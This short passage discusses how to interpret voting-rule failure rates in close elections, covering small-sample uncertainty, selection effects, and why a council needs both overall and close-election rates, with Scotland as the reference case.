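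Focusing on close elections is reasonable, since that is when voters have most reason to care about the rule. But the strictest definition of a close election leaves so few that the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 46 percent. It also selects for the near-ties that make these failures possible, so a high rate is partly a result of the selection. A council choosing a voting rule needs the overall rate too, because it doesn't know which of its future elections will be close. The rate among close elections is most useful for applying results from one place to another. A city with more three-way races than Scotland should expect more failures than Scotland's overall rate suggests.
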